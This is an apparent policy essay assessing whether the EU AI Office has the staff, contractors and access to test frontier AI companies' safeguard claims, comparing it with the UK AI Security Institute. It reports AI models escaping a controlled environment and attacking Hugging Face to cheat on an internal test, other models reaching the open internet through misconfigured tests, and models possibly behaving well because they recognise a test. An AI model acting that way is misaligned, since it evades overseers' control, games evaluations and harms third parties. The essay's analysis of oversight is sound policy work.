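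### The scientific adviser and the panel

When enforcement began, the European Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. He supports its work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation. Transformer reported that applications for the post had closed in December 2024, so the AI Office went about a year and a half after that without a lead scientific adviser.

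Abate works on the safety, verification and control of systems that use AI. Verification means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that a system stays within set limits. Someone with that training should be good at spotting when a company claims more than its tests can support. Jailbreaking takes more improvisation, and the AI Office will have to find people with that skill elsewhere.

The adviser's influence on recruitment may matter as much as his own research. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the adviser would strongly affect hiring, and that the AI Office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified one. They urged the Commission not to fill the post with an internal official, and it appointed someone from outside.

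The scientific panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms. They have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel's tasks include advising on systemic risks, evaluation methods, model classification and cross-border market surveillance. Because its remit is so broad, perhaps only a handful of the 60 could say much about a biology filter. That may be enough for a disputed question, such as whether a company's attack methods were out of date, but it isn't enough for routine testing.

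### Hired testers

The AI Office pays contractors for much of the practical work. In spring 2025, the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six lots. Five cover the four specified risks and "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth covers software, cloud infrastructure support and methods for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

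For each of the five risk areas, contractors are to help the AI Office work out scenarios and set thresholds for unacceptable risk. They are also to build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use, which are particularly useful for checking safeguard claims because companies can't train their models on them. Their other tasks are to bring in existing public tests, brief officials on new developments, and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on demand. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it.

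A consortium led by FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind the jailbreak comparison of four companies' models, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three other organisations as subcontractors. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government's testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). FAR.AI will also red-team as a subcontractor on harmful manipulation. No lead contractor for the other five lots appears to have announced its win.

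The AI Office has more expertise for checking the biology filter than its headcount suggests. FAR.AI and SecureBio, which produced some of the best public evidence on biology safeguards, now work for it under contract. Contracts also avoid the citizenship rule, which only limits whom the Commission can employ.

The lot is worth a modest €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety organisations to bid. FAR.AI expects the work to last three years, so six organisations share about €600,000 a year. That is easily enough for jailbreak tests like those in FAR.AI's own comparison. Uplift studies cost more because they require recruiting novices, supervising them for weeks and having specialists grade what they produce. A few large ones could use up most of the budget.

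The tender process is also slow. The Commission opened the tender by early May 2025, and FAR.AI announced its win in February 2026. A company can release several models in nine months. The on-demand service should avoid this delay for new biology tests, but a risk outside the six lots might require another tender.

The Commission also has its own scientists at the Joint Research Centre, which coordinated a worldwide pool of experts between September 2024 and June 2025 and published six of their studies in October 2025. Most of the studies help the AI Office decide which models fall under the rules, for instance by measuring training compute or judging whether a modified model counts as new. One examines how far safety benchmarks can help evaluate systemic risk. The studies are useful groundwork, but they don't help much to decide whether a particular filter works.

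### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is the obvious comparison because it has tested safeguards for years and published results. The figures below for the institute's staff and funding come from Transformer and date from 2025.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, including 38 in the safety unit (July 2026) | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
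| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Whom it can hire | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Power to demand access | Yes | No |
| Published safeguard tests | Apparently none | Several, including universal jailbreaks of leading models |

The staff comparison slightly overstates the institute's capacity for safeguard work, since many of its technical staff work on other things. But unlike the AI Office, the institute doesn't have to answer complaints, draft guidelines or prepare legal proceedings. The difference in published results is more informative. The institute has broken leading companies' safeguards and measured what models can do. For instance, it found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).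 Nobody outside the Commission can yet judge whether the AI Office's testers are as good.

The AI Office has the advantage over the institute on access. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, and its expertise was no use when Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it. No law required either decision.

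The two bodies could partly combine their strengths. The EU and the UK both belong to an international network of government testers that is developing shared evaluation methods, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The AI Office could use the institute's methods on models it has a legal right to examine. Confidentiality rules would make it harder to share the results.

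### How many staff would be enough

Pour Demain, a think tank, found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget appeared inadequate for its coming enforcement work. It recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The safety and compliance units now have 72 people between them, so they would have to more than double to reach that number. Even if all the proposed new staff joined these two units, they would have only 110. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the two units needed at least 200 people, and sooner than 2030.

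A staff shortage affects the AI Office's paperwork much more than its testing of filters. Testing depends more on skill than on numbers, since a few skilled attackers can break a weak filter in an afternoon, while even a hundred mediocre ones may never break a strong one. The paperwork needs more people because staff have to read Model Reports and their updates, check them against test logs, follow up on evasive answers and prepare cases that survive in court. They also have to notice when a company's reply to the August requests is inconsistent with another document.

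Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate them on the few providers with the most capable models. SaferAI isn't disinterested, since it belongs to the consortium that works for the AI Office on biology, but the advice is sensible. Under this approach, however, a smaller company's poor filter could go unexamined for a long time.

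### What access the AI Office has had in practice

On paper, the AI Office can demand any access that the company's own employees have. It is not publicly known to have used that power, and there is no publicly known case in which it got, or failed to get, a leading model before release. The closest cases concern ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic offered ENISA access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA was to be the first EU body to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners had received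 it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Because the model was already released, any weakness ENISA found would already have been available to attackers.

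It seems too generous to call these cases an early example of the AI Act at work, as The Next Web did. Article 92 contains the power to demand access, but the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive collaboration with Anthropic" in an email quoted by Techzine. Political pressure may also have helped. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined, citing short notice.

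ENISA also did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. The Next Web noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has explained which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. The configuration can affect what a test shows about safeguards. Testers who get a version with extra protections may conclude that the model is safer than it is for customers who use it without them. With fewer protections, they learn about the model's abilities but little about the safeguards.

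### Secure facilities and computing power

Part of the delay over Mythos was on the EU's side. In June, a source told Agence Europe that the EU first had to set up a framework guaranteeing secure access (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). A formal demand under Article 92 would have met the same obstacle, because a deadline for the company would not give officials a safe place to use the model.

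How serious this is depends on what the AI Office wants to test. To test the biology filter, it can send questions over the internet to the company's servers. It needs a secure place to store the answers, since some may contain dangerous biological information, but it doesn't need thousands of chips or a copy of the model.

To test how easily further training removes a model's refusals, the AI Office needs either the weights or a way to train the model on the company's machines. Holding the weights would be risky, because the Commission would become a target for the same thieves the company has to keep out and would need protection at least as good as the company's. Running a leading model would also take a great deal of computing power. Testing on the company's premises or servers avoids both problems, but the testers then rely on equipment the company controls.

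Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena. Such teams could use the companies' secure facilities and see models before release. But inspectors who spend years inside a company may come to see things its way, which is an old problem in supervision. Rotating them would help, but the AI Office has few staff.

### Unfiltered, internal and unreleased models

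Companies sometimes argue that a version of a model without its safeguards is too dangerous to hand over, but it would be hard for them to argue that no such version exists. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running with reduced refusals on cybersecurity requests so that OpenAI could evaluate them. The AI Office needs similar versions to see how much a safeguard contributes. The incident also shows why a company might hesitate to share them, because OpenAI's own test environment failed to contain the models and the AI Office has less experience running such environments.

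Models that a company uses only internally are harder for the AI Office to get access to. One of the models in the July incident was an advanced internal prototype, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026). A company can invoke the Act's research exemption for such a model, and outsiders can't test it without access. Companies must notify the Commission when a model will reach the compute threshold, so officials may at least learn that the model exists, if the company accepts that this duty applies before it decides to sell the model.

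A model released in the United States but not in the EU raises a similar problem. The AI Office could try the model through an American account, but it would have a weak basis for demanding anything more. This matters a good deal for the public, since someone in another country could use the model to plan an attack on Europe. It is less of a problem for judging a filter before European customers rely on it, because the company has to submit its Model Report by the time the model enters the EU market.

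### Pressure from the United States

A company may be unable to cooperate with the AI Office even if it wants to. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its most powerful models, cutting off users in Europe and elsewhere, after the US Department of Commerce issued an order on national security grounds, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Earlier that month, the EU had agreed on ENISA's access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

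Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The Commission cautioned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners, but neither statement could restore access. If a future American order forbade a company from showing its model to foreign officials, the company would have to break either American law or the AI Act. It might well consider the AI Act's fine of 3% of turnover less dangerous than breaking American law.

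Pressure from Washington can also make the Commission reluctant to act on what it finds. After the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Testers can still check a filter under such pressure, but if companies expect the Commission to avoid a confrontation, they have less reason to give testers good access or to fix the problems they find.

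### What the Hugging Face incident showed

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. A few days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI* (2026), the models had left a controlled environment meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

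A Commission official gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official did not say how long before, so OpenAI may have told the Commission only shortly before publishing its blog post, and after Hugging Face had already published its notice.

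If the official is right, Benifei was wrong about who knew first, but his underlying concern still holds. The Commission heard about the failure from the company whose safeguard had failed. The Commission had no means of its own to detect the failure, and before August it could not compel anyone to explain it. Hugging Face noticed because it was the victim. If the models had reached the internet without harming anyone, OpenAI might have been the only organisation able to report the failure.

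The Next Web reported in September that, by Anthropic's own published account, badly configured tests had let four of the company's models onto the open internet. The company deserves credit for looking for these cases and publishing them, but the AI Office would have had great difficulty finding them by itself.

Anyone with an account can test a company's claim about its biology filter by attacking the filter. To check a claim that the company's test environment is secure, officials need network diagrams, logs and engineers who answer honestly. The AI Office can demand the documents, and the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to McNeil. Officials still need to know which documents to demand and what to ask the staff.

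### The case that the AI Office can test safeguard claims

The AI Office can test OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about their safeguards without matching the companies' expertise. It can hire people who break safeguards professionally, and finding one serious flaw takes far less work than building the safeguard did.

The AI Office also sees more than any one company does, because it can read the Model Reports of every signatory with a systemic-risk model. An official might notice, for example, that four companies test their biology filters against conversations of 50 messages while a fifth stops at three messages. The fifth company may not know that it is behind. This advantage grows each year, and the AI Office only has to read the reports to gain it.

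Signatories also have to do most of the work, since they must run state-of-the-art tests, explain their reasoning and pay for outside evaluators. The AI Office can look for the weakest step in their argument and ask for more evidence there. The Commission has to prove its case before it can fine anyone, but it doesn't have to prove anything to ask for that evidence. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, before August the AI Office had established the structures and competencies it needed to use its powers.

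### The case that it cannot

The main weakness in this argument is that good testers are scarce. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess leading models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Companies and several governments want the same people, and the AI Office's independence rules rightly exclude some of them from particular tests.

Comparing reports works only if companies have done roughly the same things and described them in roughly the same way. Martino Lena gives an example of how easily a comparison can mislead. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, the model sometimes refused the task. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it makes the model look more capable and therefore more dangerous. A competitor that counted refusals as failures would make an equally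 capable model look less dangerous.

Martino Lena argues that better access doesn't solve this, because such choices are value judgements that look technical. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where companies have to make these judgements, and that companies state and justify their choice at each one. The Code already requires signatories to explain how they scored their tests, so an alert official could find out how OpenAI treated refusals. The list would help mainly by making every company answer the same question, which a small team needs more than a large one. But companies could also treat the list as a formality and give answers that sound good and explain little.

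Finally, the AI Office is slow for such a fast-moving field. It took about a year and a half to fill its top scientific post and nine months to find biology contractors. ENISA waited three months for access to a model, and by then the model's successor had already been released.

### How the two cases compare for different claims

The AI Office probably has the expertise and access it needs to test the claim that the biology filter withstands attack. It has capable contractors, the tests are affordable, and access over the internet is enough to begin. It should be able to expose a weak filter within weeks. Confirming that a filter is strong will be harder, because if the testers fail to break it, the Office won't know whether the filter is good or the testers lacked skill. It could reduce that doubt by giving the same team a filter with a known weakness and seeing whether they find it.

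The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is harder to check. The AI Office's contractors can estimate how much a leaked answer would help a novice, and officials will be able to compare the contractors' thresholds with the company's. But nobody knows how many people want to make a biological weapon and would use the company's model to try. The AI Office can show that a company's reasoning is careless or contradicts its own tests, but more staff would not settle which of two careful estimates is right when they differ by a factor of ten.

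When a company claims that a safeguard is "state of the art", the AI Office can compare it with confidential descriptions of most leading companies' safeguards, which outside researchers can't see. It can reject the claim if several competitors plainly do better. But it knows less about companies that haven't signed the Code, and reading a description of a filter is a poor substitute for attacking it. Without a register of accepted measures or a common test, the Office will rarely be able to confirm that a safeguard is state of the art.

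The safety unit's cybersecurity background suits it to checking claims about protecting model weights, and officials can compare a company's measures with the Code's list. The weak point is access, because the AI Office can't inspect a model provider's premises. It could therefore miss employees routinely bypassing controls that look excellent in the company's documents. Reports from outside security reviewers or a whistleblower would help. Access is also the weak point for test environments, where the companies and a victim revealed the summer's failures.

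The AI Office is least able to check claims that depend on what a model is inclined to do. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating the model's alignment with its developers' aims as the main safeguard. Officials could confirm that OpenAI ran the tests it describes and could repeat some of them. But a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, and neither the AI Office nor OpenAI has a reliable way to rule that out.
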